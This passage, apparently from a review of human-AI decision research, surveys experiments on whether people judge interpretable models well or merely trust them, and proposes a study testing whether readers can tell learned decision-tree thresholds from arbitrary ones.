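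In another experiment, 40 people saw how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. One rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the alternative for 29 of 55 (53%). The percentages swayed people (0.24 on the same scale), but the number of films had no detectable effect. The loan stump gives everyone in its lower leaf a 75% risk of default, based on four borrowers. If these results carry over, readers will pay attention to the percentage and largely ignore the number of borrowers.

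### Accepting a model and judging it

A person can accept a model's advice more often without getting any better at telling when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, lists agreement with the AI as a measure of acceptance, and over-reliance (following bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice) as measures of judgement. In the bar-exam study, the extra charts raised both agreement and over-reliance.

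Even the evidence that people are more willing to use readable models is weak. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and showed half of them the curves of an additive model. Of the 180 who had to decide beforehand whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it after seeing the curves and 60.2% chose it without them. With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The effect of letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles was much clearer, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

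In the same study, people who saw the curves missed the true number of rentals by 108.8 on average, compared with 115.9 for those who didn't, and they did slightly better whether or not they could adjust the predictions. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that reliably testing such a small effect would take about 1,300 people. In the apartment experiments, too, people followed the small, clear model no more closely than the large black box when judging ordinary apartments, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

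Concept bottleneck models let people correct the concepts behind a prediction, and those corrections show more directly how people judge a model. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), members of the public changed the concepts more often when the model was inaccurate, which suggests they noticed something was wrong.

Noticing bad reasoning can also lead people to a worse answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases where a model named the right species for a bird photograph but got some of the bird's traits wrong. In one of two versions of the task, each wrong trait lowered a person's odds of naming the right bird by 28%. The other version showed almost no effect, and the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs replication. A birdwatcher who only wants the species would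 do better to ignore the wrong traits, but a refused loan applicant has good reason to object to a false premise even if the lender's prediction is right.

Knowing the subject seems to help people reject a model's wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers answered questions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI. In several versions of the task, the online workers followed wrong suggestions more often than the tutors did. The two groups did about equally badly when the only explanation was a written reason, so expertise may protect people less against a fluent argument.

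### The missing threshold experiment

None of these experiments tests whether people can tell a learned threshold from an arbitrary one, and nobody seems to have published one that does. The experiment with arbitrary ranges of working hours comes closest, but only 11 people saw those ranges, and no comparison group saw sensible ones.

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe earlier work in which people readily accepted a rule that a city has a high quality of life if it has hosted the Summer Olympics. People gave low ratings to a rule that required at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. The unusual thresholds may have put them off, but so may the use of bands and airlines to judge quality of life.

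Recent studies of trees and loans measure whether people can follow a model and whether they trust it, not whether they can judge its thresholds. *ReShap* (2026) gave 50 people a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out its next move and rate their trust in it. A reader could get every move right even in a tree with shuffled thresholds. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) had seven acquaintances try out a simulated loan system. It approved one of them at an income of 30 thousand and refused the same person at 25 thousand, which Sunny interprets as a sign that consistency builds trust. Any threshold between those incomes would have produced the same two decisions.

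The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could train a tree on real data, then make copies that test the same inputs in the same order but use different thresholds. One copy would use thresholds with which the tree scores about as well, such as 26.5 thousand instead of 34.5 thousand in the loan example, and another would use random ones. Each participant would see one version, without knowing which, and say whether each threshold was reasonable, why, and whether they would use the tree.

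The important result is the difference in approval between versions. If 80% of readers approve of 34.5 thousand and 80% of another group approve of a random 47 thousand, their approval gives no information about the threshold. Readers who reject the random value but can't choose between 26.5 and 34.5 thousand would be doing as well as the eight loans allow. The written answers would also show how many people confidently rationalise a randomly generated number.

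At least one threshold should have a known explanation, such as 0 °C in a tree that predicts skidding. The altered copies would use 5 °C instead. If people accept both, they are probably not paying attention, and their answers about income mean little. To detect an effect as large as the one in the later apartment experiments, the study would need about 130 people for each version. It should include loan officers as well as members of the public, since the evidence from the tutors suggests that expertise matters. Half the participants could also see a plot of default rates against income, to test whether seeing the data helps people judge a threshold.
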